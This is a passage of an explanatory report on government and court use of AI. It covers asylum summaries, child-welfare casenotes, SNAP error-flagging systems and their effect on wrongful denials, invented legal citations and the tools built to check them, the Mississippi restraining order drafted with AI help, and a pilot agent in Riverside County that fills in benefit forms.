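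The Home Office has promised updated evaluations but plans no independent audit. The borders inspector found last year that one tool's effectiveness and reliability "were varied", and has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections. The Home Office doesn't tell claimants about the tools. Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* reports lawyers' opinion that this probably breaks the law.

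### Social-work records

An asylum summary usually condenses one interview, but a social-work file can contain years of notes, and an important development may be clear only from reading several of them together. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a large Canadian child welfare agency that was concerned it stayed involved with some families for too long.

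The agency's caseworkers draw up a plan with each family during the first month. In one example, the goal is for the children to grow up with parents who resolve conflicts in a healthy way, and one parent has to learn to control his anger. The caseworkers then record visits, conversations and services in casenotes. The researchers used software that groups documents by theme and Llama 3.1, a language model they chose because the records were so sensitive and it could run locally. They used the model to identify notes relevant to the plan's goals and compared the results with labels they had assigned by hand.

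The tools could help caseworkers notice progress and departures from the plan. But they missed developments that take social-work training to recognise, which is where the caseworkers most wanted help. In the example, a note that the father attended an anger management session is easy to match to the goal. Signs that his children are still afraid of him might be scattered across several notes about school and bedtime, none of which mentions anger. A progress report based on the obvious matches could make the case look ready to close.

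Moon and colleagues analysed existing records, so their study can't show how such reports would affect caseworkers' decisions. It does suggest that an AI system can help with administrative follow-up but be a poor guide to whether a child is safe.

### Why US states want to find payment errors

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps roughly 36 million Americans buy groceries. States decide who qualifies and how much they receive, while the federal government has historically paid for the benefits. To check the states' work, auditors re-examine a random sample of households that receive SNAP and estimate each state's payment error rate, which is overpayments plus underpayments as a percentage of all benefits.

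Overpayments and underpayments are added together, so a state that pays one family $100 too much and another $100 too little has made $200 of errors. Small discrepancies don't count; the cut-off was $56 in the 2024 fiscal year. Most of the errors are unintentional, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*, and the error rate excludes many common kinds of fraud, such as stealing money from recipients' payment cards.

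The 2025 federal budget law, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, made these errors much more expensive for states. From October 2027, states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of the cost of benefits, depending on the rate. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports a national rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year. It also cites a Brookings finding that 35 states could have to pay if their rates stay at that year's levels.

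Michigan's SNAP payment error rate was 9.89%. McClallen (2026), in *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*, puts the state's possible bill at $300 million, so even an expensive programme to reduce errors could easily pay for itself. Under the law, states with particularly high error rates can delay paying for up to two years, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, but states just above the threshold cannot. Allison Buffett, a health policy analyst at the Bipartisan Policy Center, told Axios that the law had helped push state governments towards AI.

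### What Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia bought

Michigan's MiCARA system uses AI and fixed rules to flag possible errors and inconsistencies in a case before the state approves it. A member of staff then decides what to do about them. The AI runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators that staff could review only a relatively small number of cases by hand, whereas the new tool could eventually scan all of them.

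In three months, MiCARA reviewed 17,500 cases and identified $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per case. The saving could be larger, since an error caught before approval might otherwise have recurred every month. But Michigan hasn't disclosed how often the flags are wrong. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan has asked for evidence that the system works, especially on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). The state's earlier automated system for unemployment claims wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud. Knezek also told the senators that MiCARA would help target the cases "most likely for fraud", although the error rate the state is trying to lower doesn't measure fraud.

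Nevada spent about $1 million on software from SAS, a data analytics company. Each month the software scores the state's benefit decisions by how likely they are to be wrong and how much money is at stake, so staff know which cases to open first. SAS (2026) reports that Nevada's caseworkers found $130,000 in monthly overpayments using the results from the first two months, and that the state faces a possible $52 million penalty. SAS sells the product, and its announcement gives no figure for underpayments, so readers can't tell whether the software also finds families who receive too little. Nevada says the system hasn't caused any wrongful denials or delays.

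West Virginia bought the same software for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027. Officials in all three states say the systems assist caseworkers and don't decide who gets benefits. Marketplace describes the AI systems that states are buying as untested, and none of the figures from Michigan or Nevada comes from an independent evaluation.

### A simulation of AI review

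Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, estimated what these reviews might achieve by simulating them, without running a language model on any case files. The simulation starts from federal audit records for the 2024 fiscal year, which list the errors that auditors found in each sampled case, and generates imaginary AI flags from them. Its main assumptions are:

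- AI can detect an error only if it leaves a trace in the file. A mistyped wage does, but income from a job that the applicant never mentioned doesn't.
- The system flags 80% of the detectable errors, and 80% of its flags are correct.
- A reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and corrects 80% of the real errors.
- Without a flag, a reviewer spends ten minutes on each part of a case, such as earned income, and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.

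Chohlas-Wood compared AI flags, a statistical model that ranks cases by their risk of error (similar to Nevada's approach), and a combination of the two. In the data, 26 states and the District of Columbia had error rates of at least 6%. The combination brought all 26 states below that threshold, but not the District. The risk model alone brought 25 of the 27 jurisdictions below it, and AI flags alone brought 19. Where both the risk model and the combination met the threshold, the risk model typically took about seven times as much reviewer time as the combination.

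AI saves time mainly by directing reviewers to likely errors. Under the assumptions, 100 flags take 500 minutes to review and lead to 64 corrections, or about eight minutes per correction. Suppose reviewers instead check earned income in 100 cases without flags, and 20 of them contain an error there. The reviewers spend 1,000 minutes and correct ten of the errors, or 100 minutes per correction.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on how slow ordinary checks are. Chohlas-Wood cites one state where experienced caseworkers checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes per case, while the simulation allows 20 minutes for the same two checks. When Chohlas-Wood halved the time for ordinary checks, the risk model cost 3.5 times as much as the combination, down from seven times. At that state's speed, it would probably cost less than twice as much, although very quick checks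 might also miss more errors. The combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions in every scenario Chohlas-Wood tested, so the finding that it is cheaper is more reliable than the factor of seven.

Chohlas-Wood varied most of the assumptions but kept the share of correct flags at 80%. If only 40% were correct, reviewers would have to check twice as many flags for each real error. That should cost about the same as doubling the time per flag. When Chohlas-Wood tested that doubling, the risk model still cost 4.2 times as much as the combination. But there would also be six times as many false flags for each real error. A false flag takes the agency a few minutes to check, but it can do an applicant much more harm if it delays her food money or leads to a demand for documents she can't get.

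The simulation also leaves out the cost of building the software. It starts from error rates that are generally lower than the official ones, which makes the 6% target easier to reach. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether AI can find these errors reliably enough in real files. The simulation makes a reasonable case for a trial, particularly at an agency with few experienced reviewers, but it can't show how accurate MiCARA or any other existing product is.

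### How the error rate can fall while eligible people lose benefits

The SNAP payment error rate comes from a sample of households that receive benefits. A family that the state wrongly turns away isn't in the sample, so its missing benefits don't count as an underpayment. The federal government measures wrongful denials separately, and the new cost-sharing rule doesn't depend on them.

Suppose 100 families in a county each qualify for $300 a month in food aid, or $30,000 in total. Ten of them have irregular wages, and the county pays each of those ten $200 too much or too little. The errors add up to $2,000, or 6.7% of benefits. The county then starts asking families with irregular wages for extra proof of income. Five of the ten can't get a letter from an employer in time, so the county rejects them. It now makes $1,000 of errors on $28,500 of benefits, a rate of 3.5%. The error rate has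 fallen from above the penalty threshold to well below it, but five eligible families no longer get food aid.

An AI system could contribute to this without making any decisions. Families with changing hours or several employers have more complicated files, so the software would probably flag more apparent inconsistencies in them. Each flag gives a caseworker a reason to ask for more documents. The caseworker also knows that approving a doubtful case might add to the error rate, while rejecting it can't. Accurate flags might have the opposite effect, because a reviewer who can resolve a discrepancy in five minutes may not need to contact the applicant.

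States can also make benefits harder to get without using AI. Vollers, in *Red states target SNAP fraud, errors under threat of costly federal penalties*, describes proposals to verify households' eligibility more often, sometimes monthly, which may create more work for agencies without reducing errors. SNAP enrolment has fallen since the 2025 law, but the law also changed other rules, and there is no good evidence yet that AI flags have caused wrongful denials. Chohlas-Wood recommends that trials track processing times, demands for documents and access to the correct benefit alongside the error rate. The early figures from Michigan and Nevada cover only potential savings.

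## Drafting court filings and court orders

Many of the sources behind a court filing are public. A lawyer arguing that a landlord broke the law, for example, cites earlier judgments that the judge can look up. This should make AI errors easier to catch than in a clinical note or an asylum summary, where the source is a conversation that few people can check. Yet lawyers, self-represented litigants and judges' staff have all relied on judgments that don't exist, because nobody looked them up in time.

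### How a false citation gets into a filing

An American case citation lists the parties, the volume and page where the judgment is published, the court and the year in a fixed format, which a language model can easily imitate. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a motion arguing that her landlord had to repair the heating before he could evict her. After the model writes the legal argument, a citation is a likely continuation. If many documents in its training data link that argument to a famous case, the model will probably cite that case. Otherwise, it may combine likely surnames, a likely volume number and a likely court into a citation to a judgment that no court ever gave.

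Newer models haven't necessarily fixed this. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement didn't last, and GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of its citations wrong. At that rate, a filing with 30 citations would contain about two wrong ones. OpenAI has released newer models since, so today's rate may differ. The newer models in the study also cited more cases per document, including obscure ones that take longer to check.

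Output from paid, specialised AI products still needs checking. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* refers to revelations that AI tools built for legal research are also less reliable than advertised.

An invented case is only the crudest kind of error. Liu and colleagues, whose project is at Princeton, list four others from real filings:

- The citation leads to a real judgment, but not the one that the filing names.
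- The page number is wrong, so the reader can't find the supporting passage there.
- The filing quotes words that don't appear in the judgment.
- The filing describes a real judgment as deciding something that it didn't decide.

Misdescription may be the most dangerous of these, because a busy judge who looks up the case will find that it exists and may not read it. Someone has to read a judgment on commercial leases to discover that it doesn't help a tenant with a broken boiler.

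Professional supervision can fail too, as shown by two English cases that the High Court dealt with in June 2025 in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*. *Use of AI-generated fake cases in court could lead to sanctions* (Moore, 2025) reports that a barrister cited five nonexistent cases in a housing dispute. She denied using AI and said she was a trainee whose written work nobody had checked. In the other case, a claim for nearly £90 million, the filings cited 18 nonexistent cases. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on that research.

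### Counting false citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a widely cited database of decisions about such errors. It includes a decision only if the court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone relied on material invented by an AI system. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, but Charlotin makes an exception for some judgments whose own errors have raised suspicions of AI use.

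The database held 979 cases when its newest entries dated from mid-December 2025. In a later version, the entries back to August 2025 fill 23 pages at 50 a page, which puts the total well above 1,100. When the database held 712 cases, about 90% of the decisions dated from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Some of the growth is probably due to judges having learned to look for the problem.

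The database can't include errors nobody noticed, and it will generally miss those that a judge dealt with in passing or that a lawyer withdrew before any ruling. It also counts decisions rather than citations, so a filing with 18 invented cases counts once. One Florida appeal appears twice in the December version. AI's role is usually inferred, since only four of the 50 newest entries in that version name a tool, and three of those name ChatGPT.

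Those 50 entries, from 3 to 15 December 2025, give a rough idea of which errors judges find. Invented cases appear in 41 of them, false quotations in 23 and misdescribed sources in 22. Of the 41 entries with an invented case, 26 also involve a false quotation or a misdescribed source, so a judge who finds one nonexistent case has good reason to check everything else in the filing. The true share of misdescribed judgments is probably higher, because searching for a case name can expose an invented case but not a misdescribed one.

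Self-represented litigants account for 31 of the 50 entries, lawyers for 18, and a judge for one. The pattern is similar in the UK, where Lee, in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, traced at least 38 decisions, 21 involving self-represented litigants and 10 involving lawyers. Some press reports attribute the errors mainly to lawyers. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, mentions at least 1,000 incidents of lawyers filing fabricated citations, but that number probably includes self-represented litigants.

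These counts show that legal training and access to paid databases haven't prevented the problem. They don't show which group is more careless, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group submits.

### Estimating how many filings AI helped to write

Most filings that AI helped to write never lead to a decision about false citations. Researchers estimate how common these filings are by using software that looks for statistical signs of machine-written text.

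Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study, published in November 2026, of complaints (the documents that open lawsuits) from county courts in four US states. In Santa Clara County, California, the researchers saw almost no signs of AI help in complaints from 2022, but saw them in over a third of the complaints they examined from 2026.

The study also shows how easily such a figure can be wrong. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. A detector typically gives each document a score, and the user chooses how high a score counts as AI-written. That choice is difficult for legal documents because their narrow vocabulary and repeated standard passages give the software fewer clues. Commercial detectors may also have been trained on little legal writing.

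To choose better settings, the Stanford team needed filings that AI had almost certainly helped to write. They built a test set, PhantomDocket, from comparison documents and filings in Charlotin's database that contain invented citations. Their method, ScoreMix, estimates the share of new filings that look more like those with invented citations than like filings from before ChatGPT.

This is a much better basis for an estimate than a detector's default settings, and the researchers call the results conservative. But the filings they knew to be AI-written came from people who had left invented cases in them. Someone who carefully rewrites a chatbot's draft may produce a complaint that looks human, so the true share could be higher. A new template that became popular after 2022 could instead make the estimate too high. The figure also does not measure quality, and a complaint that AI helped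 to write may be accurate and well founded.

Estimates for the US federal courts are lower, and they vary. *Pro Se Automation* used a random sample of 1,600 complaints from 2019 to 2026. The share that a detector flagged rose from essentially zero before AI tools became available to more than 18% in 2026.

*The New Pro Se* (2026) measured how much sentence length varies in complaints, how often words typical of AI appear and how varied the vocabulary is. It found a net increase of 9.8% in flagged complaints, or 13.9% among those not written on a standard form. It describes the measure as a proxy for AI-style writing that can't prove AI use in any one filing.

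A judge would have even less reason to trust a detector's result for a single filing. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged the writing of non-native English speakers, many of whom go to court without a lawyer. In another study it cites, paraphrasing cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. A court that penalised people based on detector results could punish an immigrant who wrote her own complaint and miss a litigant who ran an AI-written one through a paraphrasing tool. Checking whether the citations are real makes more sense, because that matters whoever wrote the filing.

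### Checking citations automatically

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes LePhantomCite, a test that Liu and colleagues built to find out whether AI could do that checking. They chose 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs written before 2022, so that AI was unlikely to have contributed to them, and introduced errors of the five kinds. If they replaced a case name, they did so throughout the brief, so that a model couldn't find the error by comparing pages. They also added 300 descriptions of judgments, written by language models for an earlier study. Only 42 of these descriptions were correct. In all, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations in the test were false.

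The researchers tested five models. GPT-5 did much better as an AI agent, searching legal databases and the web repeatedly before it gave a verdict. It caught 82.8% of the false citations this way, nearly 20 percentage points more than without the searches. Its success varied with the kind of error:

| Error | What the checker needs | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | A database of case names and citations | 100% |
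| Citation to a different case from the one named | The same database | 97.1% |
| Misdescribed case | The full judgment | 84.0% |
| False quotation | The full judgment | 82.6% |
| Wrong page number | The judgment with its official page numbers | 18.2% |

The low score for page numbers is mainly due to limited access. Free databases often omit the official page numbers, and many judgments are available only through paid services such as Westlaw and Lexis, or not even there. Neither a more capable model nor a tenant at home could check a page they can't open. Liu and colleagues recommend free public access to all judgments in their official form. Canada already has a free national database, CanLII, where people can check citations, but it doesn't allow automated searches, so AI agents can't use it.

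The agent also found more than ten real mistakes in the original briefs, such as a volume number of 216 that should have been 276. Small citation errors were common before AI, so a wrong digit is weak evidence that someone used a chatbot.

A court would also need to know how often a checker wrongly flags good citations. About a quarter of the citations in the test were false, a proportion chosen for balance that doesn't reflect real filings. Suppose a checker catches 83% of false citations and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. Given 1,000 citations in the test's proportions, it would flag about 242, and 84% of those flags would be correct. If only 1% of citations in ordinary filings are false, it would flag about 58 of 1,000, and only eight of those flags would be correct. A clerk could still save time by looking up 58 citations instead of 1,000, but a system that rejected filings automatically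 would mostly reject good ones.

Liu and colleagues suggest screening documents at or before filing and having clerks follow up on the results. Some courts already use AI to review other documents, and the Los Angeles Superior Court is working on AI review of debt claims, according to Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). The filing party could benefit most from an early check, since she could correct a false citation before her opponent or the judge had to deal with it.

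### Statements that AI wrote for witnesses

Citation checkers can't help with invented evidence. In November 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gave the Guardian a review of published judgments from England and Wales. The review found at least 25 cases in 2026 that involved AI fabrications, according to CNews' *В Великобритании идут десятки судов с выдуманными нейросетями законами и показаниями свидетелей* (2026), a Russian report on the findings. People without lawyers were the most frequent users of AI. But in a £16 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister relied on an invented judgment that he attributed to a senior judge. An acting senior prosecutor also cited an invented case.

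In the most troubling example, an investigating police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim statement for a woman whose former husband had threatened her and her children with a knife. The officer uploaded a transcript of the woman's interview and asked for the harshest and most heart-rending statement possible, one that would bring a judge to tears. TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı*, a Turkish account of the investigation, places the case in Derbyshire. The judges rejected the man's appeal but stressed that no officer should prepare a witness's statement in this way. The police removed the officer from frontline duties.

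A judge reads a victim statement as the victim's own account of what the crime did to her. If a model adds that her youngest child now has nightmares, nobody can disprove it by checking a database. The defence could compare the statement with the interview, but a mismatch would not prove the detail false, because she might have told the officer about the nightmares later. The instruction was wrong even if Copilot invented nothing, because its purpose was to affect the judge rather than to record what the victim had to say.

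Police forces in England and Wales had already received advice to stop some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements, according to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026). The advice came in August 2026, while a Derbyshire detective was under criminal investigation for allegedly using a chatbot to produce paperwork meant to influence charging decisions. The authorities are reviewing several rape convictions. It isn't clear whether the detective is the officer in the Bureau's case.

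The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has proposed that certain witness statements for trial include a declaration that AI did not generate any of the content, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI in the Courtroom*. Expert witnesses could still use AI but would have to identify and explain any use beyond administrative tasks. The consultation closed on 14 April 2026, and TRT Haber's account of the Bureau's findings still describes the declaration as a proposal.

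An Australian case in Charlotin's database shows why experts might need such a rule. Several expert reports in a disability insurance dispute contained unverified citations and inserted text, and one author couldn't confirm whether AI had added certain phrases. The tribunal gave the reports less weight.

A declaration would make a witness or her lawyer think about where the words came from, and it would make a later denial harder. But it relies on people to tell the truth about something hard to detect. The proposal also concerns civil cases, so it wouldn't have covered the Derbyshire victim's statement.

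### The Mississippi restraining order

In April 2025, Mississippi passed a law that bans diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and restricts teaching about certain "divisive concepts". Teachers, students and parents challenged it in Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch. On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge, issued a temporary restraining order blocking the law while the case continued.

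Grassley (2025), who chairs the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, listed serious errors in the order in a letter to the judge. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who weren't parties to the case, misquoted the law and made factual claims without support in the record. It also referred to invented evidence, in the form of declarations (sworn written statements) from four people who appear nowhere in the case.

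The state's lawyers asked for clarification two days later, and Wingate replaced the order the next day. The new version was still dated 20 July, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases*. It also cited Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk, supposedly a 1974 appeal decision, which does not appear to exist. The original disappeared from the docket, the court's official list of documents in the case. The state's lawyers asked Wingate to restore it and attached a copy to their request.

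Wingate declined to explain the errors, ruling that the court had no obligation to do so (Smith, 2025, *Mississippi Judge Won't Explain TRO Errors In Suit Over DEI*). Later in August he issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the case ends or a court lifts the injunction. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025) held that the law conflicted with the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

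Wingate gave no explanation until October, when he replied to Grassley's inquiry. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the July order from public documents on the docket. Someone had then posted an early draft that hadn't been through the usual checks. He called this "a lapse in human oversight". He said a second clerk would now review every draft independently and staff would attach printed copies of all cited cases.

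He also defended removing the original. A docket entry recorded the replacement, and he didn't want anyone, including self-represented litigants, to cite the faulty version. His concern was reasonable, since a false statement of law in a judge's order looks authoritative, but clearly labeling the order as withdrawn would have addressed it and kept the order in public view. The order had blocked a state law for three days, and the public had an interest in seeing why. The court clerk's office kept a copy, but the order remained on the docket only as an attachment to the state's request.

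### The Fifth Circuit's decision

Mississippi appealed the August injunction to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Before the hearing, the appeals judges told both sides to be ready to discuss moving the case to a different judge, "especially in light of the use of AI" (MyJoyOnline, 2026). The state wanted a new judge, partly for that reason (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). At the hearing on 31 August 2026, one judge asked whether they could be confident that the invented citations hadn't influenced the result (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*).

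On 22 October 2026, the three judges unanimously cancelled the injunction and, for separate reasons, sent the case to a different trial judge.

The injunction failed mainly because of its legal reasoning. Stieber (2026), in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*, explains that under the Supreme Court's Moody decision, a judge hearing this kind of challenge must first work out everything the law covers and then ask whether its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. The Fifth Circuit found that Wingate had instead accepted the plaintiffs' fears about particular books and programmes as proof, so the injunction might have failed even with perfect citations.

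The AI errors mattered more to the change of judge. The National Law Review (2026) quotes the relevant passages of the opinion, which apply a three-part test:

- Would the judge find it hard to put aside his earlier views? The Fifth Circuit thought so. He had deleted the invented facts without explaining why his order should stand without them, and the embarrassment might tempt him to prove that he had been right all along.
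- Would a new judge help to preserve public respect for the courts? The Fifth Circuit concluded that sending the case back to Wingate would damage it.
- Would the benefits of a new judge justify the duplicated work? They would, partly because the Fifth Circuit had now clarified the scope of the law.

The opinion also suggests that the judge, or "perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law. Wingate said Perplexity was only a drafting tool, and he acknowledged its use only for the July order. The opinion is therefore weak evidence that AI caused the poor legal reasoning in August.

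After the ruling, the plaintiffs had several weeks to ask for a rehearing. The law would take effect seven days after that deadline or after the court refused the request, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

### Other judgments with false content

In the same month as the Mississippi order, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit, In re CorMedix. The opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases, cited judgments for points they didn't support and attributed to the defendants statements that nobody had alleged, according to the Justice Speakers Institute. A lawyer in the case pointed out the errors. According to Legal Insurrection (2025), Neals said that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and that an unreviewed draft had again reached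 the docket by mistake.

False quotations in a judgment don't prove that AI wrote it. In December 2025, a Scottish employment tribunal ruled in Peggie v. Fife Health, a widely followed case, and readers found that the judgment included quotations that weren't in the cases it cited. The tribunal issued a correction and denied that AI was responsible, saying the error came from correspondence between the judge and a colleague. Charlotin finds this explanation unsatisfying and lists the case as alleged AI use, but people outside the tribunal can't easily tell who is right.

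### Why a court's own error is different

When a party cites an invented case in a filing, the other side has a strong reason to look it up, because exposing it can win the argument and embarrass the party that cited it. The judge can then check the citation before relying on it. This protection is weaker when the other side has no lawyer, and it largely disappears when the other side never responds to the lawsuit. Even then, a false filing has no legal force of its own.

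A judge's order takes effect before the parties can check it. The Mississippi order blocked a state law as soon as Wingate issued it, even though it referred to witnesses who did not exist. The losing side then had to ask Wingate to correct his own mistakes. Both sides had capable lawyers in the Mississippi and New Jersey cases, but a tenant who loses her home under a faulty order may not know to look up the citations, or how to do so.

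Invented facts can be harder to correct on appeal than invented law. American appeal judges generally decide legal questions for themselves, so they would normally look up a case that matters to the result. But they usually accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless those are clearly wrong, because the trial judge saw the evidence. If an order describes testimony about a cancelled lesson from a teacher who doesn't exist, an appeal judge may assume the testimony is real unless someone searches the record.

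An order can also affect people outside the case, because lawyers cite rulings as authority and a false proposition carries more weight once a judge has adopted it. Wingate gave this danger as a reason for taking down the original order.

The public record of AI errors in court orders is probably incomplete. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) describes courts as already using AI for administrative and judicial work, mostly without public attention. The best-known errors, such as naming the wrong parties, were ones a reader could recognise at once. A draft that left out a defendant's best argument would look more like an ordinary weak judgment.

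### Rules for parties and judges

Many American rules on AI in filings come from individual judges. Pfefferkorn mentions courts' standing orders on AI, but Wingate told Congress in October 2025 that neither he nor his district had issued a rule for litigants. Courts also impose conditions on particular people after a problem occurs. In six of the 50 December entries in Charlotin's database, a judge ordered someone to disclose AI use or certify citations, usually in future filings.

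Self-represented litigants may never come across a court's rule on AI before they file. Liu and colleagues note that New Jersey's December 2024 guide for these litigants doesn't mention AI. They want courts to explain the risk of invented citations, the possible penalties and how to check a case with free tools. Clear instructions would probably prevent more innocent mistakes than another duty to certify, because someone who trusts a chatbot's citations can sincerely certify that they are correct.

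In England and Wales, the High Court's Ayinde ruling made clear that lawyers must check research done with AI before relying on it. Penalties range from a public reprimand to referral to the police. Moore reports that the senior judge, Dame Victoria Sharp, said the duty to check also applies to judges.

The judiciary there also has national guidance on judges' own use of AI. The 31 October 2025 update included a definition of hallucinations, according to Counsel's *Fake cases*. The limits the judiciary confirmed in October 2026 also apply. They allow only approved tools and bar AI from making decisions.

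The two American judges described rules in their own chambers. Neals prohibits using AI for legal research or to draft opinions or orders, and has replaced his spoken instructions with a written policy. Wingate's new procedure focuses on review, and his staff already used a citation-checking product that incorporates AI. Saxena reported in April 2026 that AI was reaching American courtrooms before the rules to govern it.

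Neals already had a ban, which his intern broke, and Wingate already had a review process, but in both cases someone posted the document before anyone had completed the checks. A court could prevent this by having its filing software block an order until a named person has recorded that the citations, quotations and parties are correct.

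## Filling in forms and acting on a case

A caseworker can discard a bad summary, and a lawyer can delete a citation to an invented case before filing. But once an AI agent has submitted a form or phoned a client, someone outside the office has the result and may already be relying on it. Correcting a mistake then depends on other people, and some of its effects can outlast the correction.

The same language model can run a drafting tool or an agent. Code for America (2026), a US non-profit, is building tools on Anthropic's Claude model to answer caseworkers' questions about SNAP, review eligibility documents and draft letters. The first tool looks up policy through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to outside data and software. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the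 US National Institute of Standards and Technology, discusses the same protocol as a way for agents to use external tools. The tools an office connects therefore determine whether a model can only look up a rule or can also change a case.

The best-documented agents in this field fill in benefit forms and telephone patients. In the courts, agents that handle filings are still mostly proposals.

### One application, step by step

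Suppose a mother applies for food aid at a county office. Her caseworker has an agent that can read the office's records, fill in the state's online form and submit it. The mother's payslip shows she earns $900 every two weeks.

The agent first looks for the client's record. If another client has the same name and the agent opens the wrong file, it can fill in the form with the other client's details, and every answer will match a real document. The caseworker can clear the form if she notices before it is submitted. After submission, the state has the other client's personal information, and deleting the application doesn't undo the disclosure.

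Next, the agent extracts her income. She earns $900 every two weeks, and with 26 paydays a year that averages $1,950 a month. If the agent copies $900 into the box for monthly income, she appears to earn less than half of what she does. It could also put her take-home pay in a box meant for pay before tax, since both figures are on the payslip. A caseworker can correct either number in seconds before submission. If the county approves the application with either error, it may overpay her for months and then ask for the money back.

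A form may ask questions that the documents don't answer, such as whether the applicant shares meals with anyone else at her address. The agent may fill in "No", which looks exactly like an answer she gave, whereas a blank box would have prompted someone to ask her.

After filling in a form, the agent either submits it or stops for confirmation. Benefit forms usually end with a declaration that the answers are true. If the agent submits the form before the applicant has read it, the agent makes a false statement in the applicant's name. The applicant can send a correction, but the first version may stay in the file, and an official could later ask why the answers changed.

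An agent that stops to wait for a person can also miss a deadline. If the caseworker goes home at five and the form is due at midnight, it goes in late. Payments often start from the date an application arrives, so the delay can cost the applicant money that she may not recover. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. When an application has a deadline, this is safe only if someone is available in time.

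### A form-filling agent in Riverside County

Nava, a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit Amplifi developed an agent to fill in application forms, and tested it at the Children and Families Commission in Riverside County, California. The agent takes a client's details from the commission's case management system and enters them into the forms in its own web browser. About a dozen staff took part in the test, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers' service delivery* (2026), and Google contributed a $1.5 million grant.

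Nava Labs' *How to scope and define human-centered agentic AI tools* describes an agent that could submit forms, but its developers left that step to the caseworker and client to preserve trust and accountability. They also don't let the agent determine eligibility, although it can flag something odd, such as a man over 70 applying for pregnancy support.

Nava Labs' *How to adapt agentic AI for caseworkers* describes an agent that lists the information it expects to be missing before it fills in a form, so the client can start looking for a medical record, for example, straight away. While filling in the form, the agent pauses if it reaches an important gap, such as an unknown income or Social Security number. At the end, the caseworker sees a summary of the answers with labels showing where they came from. Buttons let the caseworker stop the agent or take over its browser at any point.

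The labels show which answers the agent copied from a record and which it inferred. In one early error, the agent answered "No" to the question "Homeless?" for a client who had a mailing address on file, though someone without a home may collect post from a shelter or a relative. Caseworkers spotted the mistake, and a label marking the answer as inferred would help a reviewer find others like it. Labels offer less protection against outdated records, because last year's address would still be correctly labelled as copied from a record.

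The pilot has ended. Nava Labs (2026) reports that caseworkers used the tool with real families, and it presented the results at an online event on 27 August 2026. The published descriptions of the pilot rely on staff feedback rather than measured accuracy. ExecutiveBiz's *Nava Labs Releases Open-Source AI Toolkit to Support Public Benefits Caseworkers* reports a 40% improvement in decision accuracy among 125 caseworkers, but for a separate chatbot that answers policy questions.

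Nava Labs tracks how often caseworkers stop the agent or take control, as a sign of trust and accuracy. A low number is hard to interpret, because the agent might be filling in forms correctly or the caseworker might be looking at the client instead of the screen. The designers hid the running list of the agent's actions partly because it distracted caseworkers. The tool is meant to give caseworkers more time to talk with clients, but checking the form still takes some of their attention.

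### A calling agent for Medicaid renewals

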